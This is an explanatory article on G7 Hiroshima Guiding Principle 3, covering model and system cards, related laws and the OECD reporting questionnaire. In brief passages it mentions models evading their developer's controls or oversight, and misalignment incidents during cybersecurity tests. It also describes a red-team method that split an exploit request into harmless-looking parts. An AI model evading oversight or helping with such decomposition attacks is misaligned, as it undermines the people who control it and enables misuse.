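# Hiroshima Guiding Principle 3: Public Reports on What Advanced AI Systems Can Do, Cannot Do and Should Be Used For

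## What Principle 3 asks for and where its wording came from

In Principle 3 of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 governments ask organisations that build advanced AI systems to tell the public what each system can do, what it cannot do, and what people should and should not use it for. It is one of eleven principles in the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, which the G7 leaders issued on 30 October 2023. An organisation meets the request by publishing a transparency report with each significant release of a system. Developers mostly do this through documents called model cards and system cards.

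The G7 is a forum of seven large industrial democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in which the European Union also takes part. It cannot make laws. RTÉ reported that G7 leaders, at their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text, images or music. This began the Hiroshima AI Process, or HAIP. Later G7 presidencies have continued it, most recently France's in 2026, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group.

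The Hiroshima process produced two companion texts in October 2023, and the leaders welcomed both in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). The guiding principles are the shorter text. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers the same eleven subjects in more detail and turns each principle into an action. Action 3 expands on Principle 3 with examples of what a report should contain.

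Both texts are voluntary. The G7 calls the Code "voluntary guidance" and asks organisations to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Each country may apply the texts in its own way, and neither text sets a penalty for a developer that publishes nothing. The governments promised to work on monitoring tools with the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which now runs a questionnaire on how organisations apply the Code.

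### The wording, clause by clause

In the headline sentence, the G7 asks organisations to "publicly report advanced AI systems' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The G7 does not define these three terms or give examples in the principle itself. In ordinary usage, a capability is something the system can do, such as write working software, and a limitation is something it cannot do reliably or at all, such as cite only real court cases. A domain of use is a field or type of task. For example, drafting letters might be an appropriate domain and deciding asylum claims an inappropriate one. The G7 also does not specify whether an "inappropriate" use is one that the developer forbids, one at which the system performs poorly, or one that is risky, so a developer could complete that part of a report by copying its terms of service.

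The term "advanced AI systems" is only slightly more precise. It covers "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models (large models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI systems. There is no threshold for computing power, test performance or number of users, so developers have to judge for themselves whether their systems qualify.

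The duty to report applies to "all new significant releases", but "significant" isn't defined either. A new flagship model presumably qualifies. It is much less clear whether the term also covers a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model, an update under an unchanged name, or a release to a few selected customers. The number of reports a developer has to publish depends on how it interprets the term.

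The G7 asks for "meaningful information" that is "sufficiently clear and understandable", but it doesn't set a minimum length, a format or a list of tests. The rest of the sentence does set a practical standard, which is that the information should enable people to interpret the system's output and use the system appropriately. Because this standard depends on the reader's understanding, a very long report could fail it as easily as a very short one.

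Principle 3 names deployers and users as the readers of these reports. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system or offers it to others, such as a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model. The G7 does not define "deployer" or "user" here, and it qualifies the duty towards both with "as appropriate and relevant". The principle does not mention regulators, outside researchers, or people who are affected by a system without using it, such as a job applicant whose CV it sorts. This fits poorly with the headline's stated purpose of "sufficient transparency" and, through it, greater accountability, because accountability needs somebody who can check a developer's account and object to it, and ordinary users rarely can.

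Finally, "robust documentation processes" should support and inform the reporting. The idea is that a public report should be based on records made while the organisation built and tested the system. The G7 does not ask organisations to publish those records in full, and it does not define "robust".

### What Action 3 adds

In the Code of Conduct the G7 repeats nearly all of this and then gives four examples of what the documents should include:

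- details of the evaluations carried out for safety, security and societal risks and for risks to human rights;
- the capacities of the model or system, and those significant limitations in performance that bear on where its use is appropriate;
- a discussion and assessment of its effects on safety and society, such as harmful bias, discrimination, threats to privacy and effects on fairness;
- the results of the red-teaming that the organisation did to judge whether the system was fit to leave the development stage.

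Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. The G7 gives more detail on which risks matter under Action 1 of the Code, which deals with testing. The list includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, control of physical systems and critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, and threats to democratic values. A developer that followed both actions would test for these risks and then publish details of the tests.

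Under Action 3, organisations should also keep the documents "up-to-date", a duty that Principle 3 lacks. A developer following only the principle could publish once on release day and stop, but under the Code it should revise the report if, for example, users find a serious weakness three months later. Action 3 sets no interval for updates.

The drafting weakens the list in two ways. The four items follow the words "for example", so a report that leaves one out does not clearly depart from the Code. The sentence that introduces them also covers instructions for use and "relevant technical documentation" as well as the reports, so an organisation could argue that its red-teaming results belong in the technical documentation, which it might not publish.

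Three other principles also involve disclosure. Principle 4 concerns sharing information about incidents and risks among developers, governments, civil society and academia. Principle 5 concerns an organisation's governance and risk management policies, regardless of which systems it releases. Transparency about training data comes under Principle 11, so a transparency report can cover all four examples in Action 3 without describing the data used to train the system.

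### From a White House pledge to a G7 principle

Most of this wording is older than the G7 texts. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The sixth, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The G7's phrase differs only in how it describes the models or systems. The companies promised a report for "all new significant model public releases" within scope, and the same document already calls these "transparency reports" elsewhere.

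Action 3 also lists the same four contents for a report as the White House did, in the same order: the safety evaluations a company had run, the model's significant limitations, its effects on social problems such as bias and unfair treatment, and the results of adversarial testing. The White House phrase "significant limitations in performance that have implications for the domains of appropriate use" went into the Code word for word.

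A week after the companies signed, the US secretaries of state and commerce, Blinken and Raimondo, wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that they would work through the Hiroshima Process to "expand and internationalise these commitments". By then the administration had consulted twenty governments on the commitments, including its six G7 partners, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In November Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador-at-large for cyberspace and digital policy, told senators that the finished code "draws heavily from the voluntary commitments" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition*, 2024). Fick's remark alone would not prove much, since officials like to claim authorship of a successful text, but the wording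 of Principle 3 supports it.

The G7's own first version appeared in a statement by its digital and technology ministers on 7 September 2023 (G7, 2023). The statement offered ten possible principles, and the third was the White House phrase with a few words on transparency added at the end. The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), a fuller draft, followed in October and introduced the two explanatory paragraphs, including the phrase "meaningful information" and the references to deployers and documentation. The table compares the four versions.

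| Version | What the report is about | Stated purpose | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | "model or system" | users should understand known capabilities and limitations | users |
| G7 ministers, 7 September 2023 | "models" | "ensuring sufficient transparency" | not stated |
| G7 draft, October 2023 | "advanced AI systems" | "to support ensuring sufficient transparency" | deployers and users |
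| G7 final text, 30 October 2023 | "advanced AI systems" | as in the draft, "thereby contributing to increase accountability" | deployers and users, "as appropriate and relevant" |

The paragraph on clear and understandable information has no counterpart in the White House text, but its test is very nearly that of Article 13 in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act. Article 13 would have required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* describes the Commission's work on the principles and the Code with its G7 partners, and calls the result consistent with the AI Act. A European origin for the paragraph is therefore likely, but not certain.

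Outsiders had little time to change the draft. The EU took comments until 20 October, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence*. The leaders issued the final text ten days later. Jones Day's *Draft Principles on Advanced Artificial Intelligence Signal Increased Efforts Toward Global Cooperation* (2023) reports that the US patent office and the Departments of State and Commerce also asked for comments. Japan's consultation ran from 24 October to 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*, so it closed six days after the text was final.

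In the final version, the G7 added a clause on accountability to the headline but nothing to the paragraphs beneath it to support that clause, such as a body to receive the reports or a way to challenge them. Most of the other edits loosened the request. The duty to be understandable is now qualified by "as appropriate and relevant", and the documentation no longer has to be "internal". The G7 also narrowed the scope from "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI" to the most advanced ones.

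The G7 version is broader than the White House pledge in some respects and softer in others. In July the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already released, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, so a company launching a model equal to GPT-4 would not have had to publish a report. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which brought in companies behind the frontier. The G7 dropped the comparison with existing models. It also added human rights, security and privacy to the reports' contents, and left out a qualification that companies had to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as disclosure was responsible. But the G7 version is a recommendation to anyone who chooses to follow it, whereas named companies made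 the White House pledge. The G7 also introduces its list of contents with "for example", a phrase the White House list lacks.

Days after the July announcement, the law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that the reporting commitment did not specify how often or in how much detail companies must report, and that the commitments had no enforcement mechanism. The Code's duty to keep reports up to date partly addresses the question of frequency, but the criticisms about detail and enforcement apply equally to the G7 texts.

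In December 2023 the ministers combined the October texts and an earlier OECD report on generative AI into the G7's *Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework*. They also issued the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, which extends the eleven principles beyond developers to everyone who deploys, provides or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate". It repeats the headline of Principle 3 but omits the explanatory paragraphs, and the G7 concedes that only developers can apply some elements of the principles. The G7 therefore also asks a company that builds a product on somebody else's model to report publicly, but doesn't specify which parts of the report that company should write.

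## How model cards and system cards carry out the principle

Model cards and system cards existed before 2023 and could already include most of the information the G7 asked for, though the G7 texts don't name a document that would satisfy Principle 3.

### The original model card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed that developers attach a one- or two-page record to each trained model they release. They complained that people discovered systematic errors only after a model was in use and had harmed someone. Commercial face analysis software, for example, made more mistakes on darker-skinned women, and customers had no way of knowing this in advance.

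The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, test results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Under intended use, the developer lists the main uses, the intended users, and the out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues modeled the out-of-scope entry on warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). The developer should break test results down by group, such as age or gender, and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide a high error rate for some people.

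Mitchell and colleagues wrote two sample cards. The first describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its intended uses include finding smiling photos in an album. The card rules out detecting emotion, because the people who labelled the photos judged only how a face looked. In tests, when the program labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The paper therefore suggests using it where finding a smile matters more than confirming that there isn't one. This advice about use follows directly from the test results, as the G7 also wanted in a transparency report.

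The other sample card covers a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The program's first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but the fifth treated such terms much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with each new release of a model. They also warned that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and thought standard formats were unlikely to prevent misleading cards any time soon.

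### From model card to system card

Model cards spread partly because they became easy to write. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, lists web tools for writing them, a guidebook from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and lessons from Code.org and Kaggle. It also found that model cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, so developers had some commercial reason to write them.

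A card of one or two pages suits a smile detector better than it suits a large language model, which people can use for thousands of tasks. A language model's behaviour also depends on what surrounds it, including filters that block requests and the standing instructions a product gives it. Developers therefore began to write system cards, which describe the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments. It describes how more than 50 outside experts probed the model for dangerous behaviour.

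The main addition in system cards is adversarial testing, which Mitchell and colleagues had listed as a separate tool that could complement a model card. By the time the G7 wrote Action 3, developers therefore had a single format that could hold all four of its examples.

### A worked example: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. The two are one model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity, while direct access to Mythos is limited to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic replaced both in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The main safety chapters of the newer card still come in the same order, judging by Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

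The table shows where a reader can find each of Action 3's four contents in the 5.1 card.

| Action 3 | Place in the card | Example of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of risks to safety, security, society and human rights | Chapters 2 to 6 | Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 245 of 250 trials on a Firefox test |
| Capacities and significant limitations | Chapter 8 for capacities; limitations are spread over the summary and several chapters | Output quality varies by language |
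| Effects on safety and society, such as bias | Mainly section 4.4 | 100% accuracy on bias questions whose correct answer is "unknown" |
| Red-teaming results | Sections 2.2.2, 3.5 and 5.2 | Testers at 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing they could turn into a weapon |

The evaluations of dangerous capabilities are detailed. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use such a weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. It scored 0.58 on a virology test with images, where experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold but not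 the higher one, partly because expert testers found that it made order-of-magnitude errors, presented guesses as figures and rarely had new ideas.

Human rights get much less attention. The card has no chapter or section under that name, although some of the tests are relevant. In one, Anthropic gave the model 112 harmful computer tasks, some of which involved surveillance or unauthorised data collection. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of them, and the earlier Claude Opus 5 refused 93.75%. In longer conversations, Mythos 5.1 also handled requests about tracking and surveillance worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5. The card does little to connect these results or explain how the model might affect privacy or dissidents.

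The limitations are similarly scattered, and some of the most useful are in the safety results. Anthropic simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm and measured how often the model behaved appropriately throughout. Testers first used the API, the interface that other companies use to build products, and gave the model no standing instructions. The rate was 60%, with a margin of error of 14 points. With the instructions that Anthropic uses in its own app, it was 94%. A company that builds a counselling service on the API needs to know the 60% figure, and Anthropic does advise such developers to add their own safeguards. But the figure is on page 67, in a chapter on safeguards, where a small company could easily miss it.

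Anthropic tested for bias with a standard set of questions about pairs of people. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. When the text doesn't give the answer, the right response is "unknown", and Mythos 5.1 got every such question right. When the text did give the answer, its accuracy was 89.9%, up from 84.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also compared the model's responses to 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political positions and rated 98.3% as even-handed.

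These tests measure answers to prepared questions, whereas Action 3 calls for an assessment of a system's effects on society. The difference matters most for influence campaigns. Anthropic had a version of the model with reduced safety training run two simulated campaigns, and it scored 29.5 out of 32 on suppressing votes and 28.5 on deepening social divisions. Other copies of Claude played the targets, so Anthropic couldn't tell whether real people would have changed their minds and classed the result as inconclusive.

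The red-teaming sections describe partial failures as well as successes. Trajectory Labs, an outside contractor, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 write attacks on known software flaws. The contractor never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it succeeded by splitting the job into requests that looked harmless and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. This account is more useful to a deployer than a pass result alone, because it describes the kind of misuse that the safeguards don't catch.

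### What the card leaves to other documents

Anthropic's card matches Principle 3 least well on appropriate and inappropriate uses. It covers prohibited uses in one sentence, which refers the reader to a separate Usage Policy. That policy applies to Anthropic's models in general and doesn't list tasks this particular model does badly. The original model card was only a page or two long and put intended and out-of-scope uses near the top, so Anthropic's card is a step backwards in this respect, despite being a hundred times as long.

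Product pages contain some facts that affect everyday use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the system automatically passes many flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model, and organisations doing legitimate work can apply for looser safeguards. Using the model also requires 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. A hospital or a security firm would want to know this before signing a contract.

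Anthropic gives its overall assessment of catastrophic risk in another document, a periodic risk report on all its models. Anthropic explains in the 5.1 card that it publishes a card with each release and uses it to say whether the new model changes the assessment in the latest risk report. This division is reasonable because many risks depend on safeguards that several models share, but someone who reads only the card misses part of the assessment.

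Anthropic has tried to help non-specialists through its Transparency Hub, a website with information on how it develops and tests models and enforces its rules. The OECD's *Building trust in AI*, an article that gives Anthropic's own account of the Hub, concedes that standard model cards "often fail to communicate key information to non-specialists". Anthropic responded with a shorter "model report" that gives the essential facts and test results for each model in a form that makes models easier to compare.

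Pairing a short summary for general readers with a long card for specialists is sensible, and it fits the G7's request for "clear and understandable" information better than the card alone. But the developer decides which facts are essential enough for the summary. If it left out the 60% figure on suicide conversations, for example, the readers who most needed that figure would probably never see it.

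### Which releases get a card

Developers have interpreted "new significant releases" in different ways. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first version was experimental. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the principle, because Google had announced the model as its most intelligent yet and people were already relying on its answers. Labels such as "experimental" or "preview" describe the developer's plans and are a poor guide to how significant a release is for users.

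OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model. The G7 texts partly support this argument, since they cover only "the most advanced" systems. But a model can be widely used without being the most capable, and its users still need to know its limits. Anthropic, by contrast, published a full *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a model that, in the company's words, "does not advance our capability frontier".

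Variants of a model raise a similar problem. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. For GPT-5.5 Pro, which does more computing in parallel, OpenAI generally relied on its tests of the standard model and ran separate tests only where the extra computing could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. This avoids repeating tests, but the developer has to judge in advance which results will carry over.

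Developers sometimes publish a card for a model the public can't use. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing the model generally. Anthropic says it restricts access to the later Mythos models because of the risk of misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The White House commitments would not have required a card here, because they applied to "public releases". The G7 dropped the word "public", so a release to selected customers arguably counts under Principle 3.

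A model that a company uses only internally almost certainly does not count, since the company has not released it. Such a model can still cause harm, for instance by evading its developer's controls while writing the company's software. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, applies to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. Anthropic's risk reports cover all its models at the time of publication, apparently including unreleased ones, but neither company's approach gives the public a card for each internal model.

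Action 3 also asks organisations to keep their documents up to date after release. Anthropic revised the Mythos Preview card after one day, partly to remove a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model, and corrected several figure labels in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after two days. New evidence about risk may appear in other documents. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents during cybersecurity tests, and repeated the change in the 5.1 card the following month. Someone who read only an older card could miss the change.

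### Laws that require similar documents

Since 2025, some governments have made parts of this reporting compulsory. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the trade publication The Paypers, summarises its requirements. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and a voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply.

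| Instrument | Trigger | Contents | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Intended uses, restrictions on use, languages and types of output; large developers add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | The public | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| RAISE Act | Developer has over $500 million in annual revenue | Includes a safety framework, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | The public for the framework, the state for incidents | $1 million for a first violation |
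| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Technical documentation, information on capabilities and limitations, and a summary of training data | Authorities on request, and companies that build on the model; the public gets only the training summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | A signatory's model poses systemic risk | A Safety and Security Model Report | The EU's AI Office; a public summary where needed to manage the risk | None of its own, but the Act's fines still apply |

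SB 53 is the closest of these to Principle 3. Developers must publish a transparency report by the day they deploy the model, so a three-week delay like Google's would now break the law for any model in scope. They may use a system card or model card as the report. It must also state the intended uses and any general restrictions, which Anthropic's card mostly leaves to another document. However, the law covers a much narrower range of risks than Action 3. It concerns catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people, so a developer could comply without publishing anything about bias, discrimination or privacy.

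Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models used only inside the company. The public does not see these summaries.

The EU asks for more detail but publishes less of it. It gives companies that build products on someone else's model a right to information about the model's capabilities and limitations, which Principle 3 only recommends providing. Ordinary users have no such right. The Model Report, which contains the fullest account of severe risks, goes to the AI Office. It is unrelated to the short "model reports" on Anthropic's Transparency Hub.

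OpenAI has one framework for both California and the EU. The company treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as the same kind of document, and says it also publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports at launch. For its most capable models under EU law, OpenAI will decide every six months whether the Model Report needs an update. It can skip the update if, for example, the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. This commitment is firmer than anything in the Code of Conduct.

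Companies can also reuse the evidence they collect for the EU when they answer the OECD's voluntary questionnaire on the Code of Conduct. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, compared the EU rules with the questionnaire's second version. It found that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those, or slightly less than half of all the questions, align strongly or partially. The overlap could benefit the public because companies publish their answers to the OECD, while much of what they prepare under EU law goes only to regulators and business customers.

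## How the OECD collects reports on the principle

The G7 promised tools for monitoring the Code of Conduct in 2023. Following the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, its digital and technology working group asked the OECD to develop ways of monitoring how organisations apply the Code, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD ran a pilot that year and opened the Reporting Framework, an online questionnaire, on 7 February 2025, by CAIDP's account. An organisation's answers make up its HAIP report, which the OECD publishes in full on its website.

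### Who may report and what the OECD checks

The conditions for taking part are light. According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an organisation must come from an eligible jurisdiction, answer every question, declare that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every twelve months. Organisations outside the G7 can take part, and the OECD has published reports from India, Israel and Korea. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that a report takes about three to four hours. That is short for a questionnaire with topics ranging from insider threats to environmental effects, and the estimate suits organisations that already have the relevant documents and only need to summarise or link to them.

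Before publishing a report, the OECD's secretariat checks that the organisation is eligible, has answered all the questions and has provided working links. It may also ask for supporting information that stays private. But it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", so a published report could contain false answers.

An organisation that commits to the Code and completes the questionnaire appears under the "HAIP Brand", a public listing with its name, logo and report. The OECD warns that a listing does not endorse the organisation's practices or systems, or certify that it complies with the Code. A customer who sees the logo can infer little more than that the organisation answered the questions.

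The OECD can remove an organisation from the listing if the organisation is ineligible, goes more than a year without submitting a new report, or ignores a request for more information. It can also remove one that knowingly gave inaccurate information or acted in a way that doesn't match its report. This last ground is the only real sanction in the arrangement. But the secretariat doesn't check the substance of reports, so somebody else would probably have to discover the mismatch, and the OECD doesn't explain in its FAQ how an outsider could alert it to one.

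### Question 3a

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, now known as version 1, has 39 questions in seven sections. Question 3a, one of five on transparency, covers the request in Principle 3. The other four cover sharing the results of risk evaluations, privacy policies, training data and any other methods of transparency. The sections on identifying risks, on managing them and keeping systems secure, and on governance and incidents have eight questions each. Research and "human and global interests" have four each, and the labelling and tracing of AI-generated content has two.

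In 3a the OECD asks whether an organisation publishes "clear and understandable reports and/or technical documentation" on its systems' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use. It then asks three things about those documents:

- how often the organisation usually updates them;
- how they reflect new significant releases;
- which of five kinds of information the organisation makes public.

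Four of the five kinds are the examples from Action 3, and the fifth is other technical documentation and instructions for use.

The questionnaire makes Action 3 more demanding in one respect. Under the Code, a developer can leave out its red-teaming results without comment, but in the questionnaire it has to state whether it publishes them. This makes an omission visible, at least if the developer answers item by item. The question about updates similarly makes it easier to see whether a developer meets the Code's duty to keep documents up to date. Like the G7, the OECD didn't define "significant", but it gave organisations a place to explain how they interpret the word.

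The questionnaire also shifts the reporting from AI systems to developers' publishing practices. Under Principle 3, a developer tells the public about a system, for instance that it writes working software but invents court cases. A complete and truthful answer to question 3a could leave out everything the developer's systems can or cannot do. The developer could even answer "no", and the secretariat would have no reason to reject the report.

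A HAIP report is therefore no substitute for a model card or system card. It can help a reader find the cards, and it records the organisation's policy so that others can compare it with what the organisation later does. It also can't replace the cards because developers publish cards when they release models but submit HAIP reports on a regular schedule, and they may release several models between one questionnaire and the next.

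### Three answers from April 2025

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on 15 April, Anthropic answered most questions only by naming a section of its Transparency Hub. Its answer to 3a is three sentences long. On the frequency of updates, Anthropic pointed to the Hub and to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its current model at the time, but did not say how often it makes them. It wrote that it publishes a card or an addendum with each new model and updates the Hub accordingly. On the five kinds of information, it wrote, "All of the information listed is included in publicly available documentation."

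The sentence about new releases is useful because readers can test it. Anthropic's later decision to publish a full card for Claude Sonnet 5, which didn't advance the frontier, is consistent with it. The sentence about contents is much harder to test because it covers topics from red-teaming to human rights without indicating which page deals with each one, or whether a topic gets a chapter or a passing mention. Anthropic's 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on human rights, but the company could probably point to its scattered tests on surveillance and give the same answer.

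Answering with links saves Anthropic from maintaining two versions of the same text and takes readers to the newest information. But Anthropic can change the linked pages at any time, so the HAIP report is a poor record of what the company told the public in April 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published the same day, has much fuller answers. In response to 3a, OpenAI wrote that it publishes system cards for "frontier models and other significant launches", and that these discuss appropriate and inappropriate uses. It also referred readers to its usage policies and to the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. At the end of the section, it listed eleven system cards and one addendum, from the image generator DALL-E 2 to GPT-4.5.

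The most informative part is OpenAI's rule for which releases get a card. OpenAI "typically" publishes one when a release advances the frontier of capabilities or presents new risks. That is narrower than Anthropic's rule of a card or addendum with every model, and it explains why OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card the same month. Both rules fit the G7's phrase "all new significant releases," so a reader could have predicted from the two HAIP reports, but not from the phrase alone, that the companies would treat a mid-range model so differently.

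OpenAI was vaguer about the rest. It did not say how often it updates the cards, and it wrote that they cover "various risks", such as safety, security and societal risks, without going through the five kinds of information. In answer to a separate question on training data, it said that it describes its sources only "at a high level", partly to protect trade secrets.

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software and builds on other companies' models as well as its own, wrote that it updates its documents "generally, on a regular basis" and keeps a log of changes to its trust and compliance documentation. As an example of a significant release, it said it had updated all relevant documents for Agentforce, its AI agent product. Of the five kinds of information, it named only technical documentation and instructions for use. This may understate what the company makes public, because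 it wrote in its next answer that it publishes information about its red-teaming on its website.

Much of the transparency that Salesforce described elsewhere in the section is for its customers, such as an audit trail where a customer's administrators can see what an AI agent did, why, and with what data. This log may be more useful than a public card to a company that runs the agent, but it doesn't help the person talking to the agent.

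Salesforce's answer fits a wider pattern. In September 2025, Perset and Fialho Esposito, in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed the first 20 HAIP reports for the OECD. They found that firms with consumer products tend to publish model cards or system cards, while firms that supply other businesses often disclose such information through contracts. Disclosure by contract can serve deployers well, since a bank can demand the test results that matter for its own product. But Principle 3 is a request to report *publicly*, and a contract leaves out ordinary users, researchers and any deployer without the bargaining power to ask. (The OECD now describes the paper as an analysis of all 25 reports from 2025, but five of those appeared only after the paper did.)

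### Version 2.0

The free-text answers in version 1 were hard to compare. For example, Anthropic wrote three sentences, while OpenAI gave lists. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, made the same complaint. The OECD tested a new version with organisations from seven countries and launched it in Paris on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) says it hoped above all that the new version would attract smaller companies.

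In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, respondents first state whether they are model developers, application developers, deployers or a combination of these. Each question has symbols showing the roles it mainly concerns. The question on sources of training data is mainly for model developers, while question 15, which replaces question 3a, is for all three roles. The G7's 2023 principles for all AI actors had left it unclear what a company should report if it builds a product on somebody else's model. The OECD now expects such a company to answer question 15, but still doesn't specify how to divide the work with the model's supplier.

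Most questions now combine tick-boxes with space for text. The table compares the contents of a report under Action 3 with the two versions of the checklist.

| Action 3 | Version 1, question 3a | Version 2.0, question 15.A |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of risks to safety, security, society and human rights | "details and results" | "summary of results" |
| Effects on safety and society, such as bias | Separate item | Same box as the evaluations |
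| Capacities and significant limitations | Separate item | Separate box, which also mentions appropriate and inappropriate uses |
| Red-teaming results | "results" | "summary of results" |
| Technical documentation and instructions for use | Separate item | Separate box |
| Not among the four examples | None | Boxes for risk management policies, monitoring of interactions between agents, and plain-language summaries |

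Some of these changes help the reader. The OECD now asks any organisation that ticks a box for links to the published information, which would have improved Anthropic's 2025 answer considerably. The box for plain-language summaries now makes the G7's phrase "clear and understandable" concrete. For updates, an organisation can now choose between "at or before major product releases", a regular interval that it has to specify, and another trigger such as an incident.

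Other changes make the answers less informative. A summary of results gives readers less than details and results would, and an organisation that has tested for bias but never looked at human rights can tick the same box as one that has done both. Question 15.A also asks about documentation "for any of your AI products", so a company with ten products could tick the red-teaming box if it documents red-teaming for only one.

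In Question 15, the OECD asks whether the organisation publishes reports on capabilities, limitations and uses, and whether these are clear to non-technical audiences, but it provides only one set of boxes (yes, no or not applicable) for both questions. A developer whose only publication is a 200-page card for specialists would have to answer yes to the first and probably no to the second. It would presumably tick "yes", so anyone who counts the ticks would overestimate how many organisations write for ordinary readers.

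The new version also covers AI agents, which can plan and act with some autonomy and use tools such as a web browser or a payment system. Version 1 had no question specifically about them. The OECD now asks in question 14 whether organisations develop or deploy agents. Those that do must state which controls they apply, such as limits on what the agent may do, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring and logs. One of the tick boxes is "not currently implemented", which makes a candid answer easier than a blank text field would.

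### Who has reported

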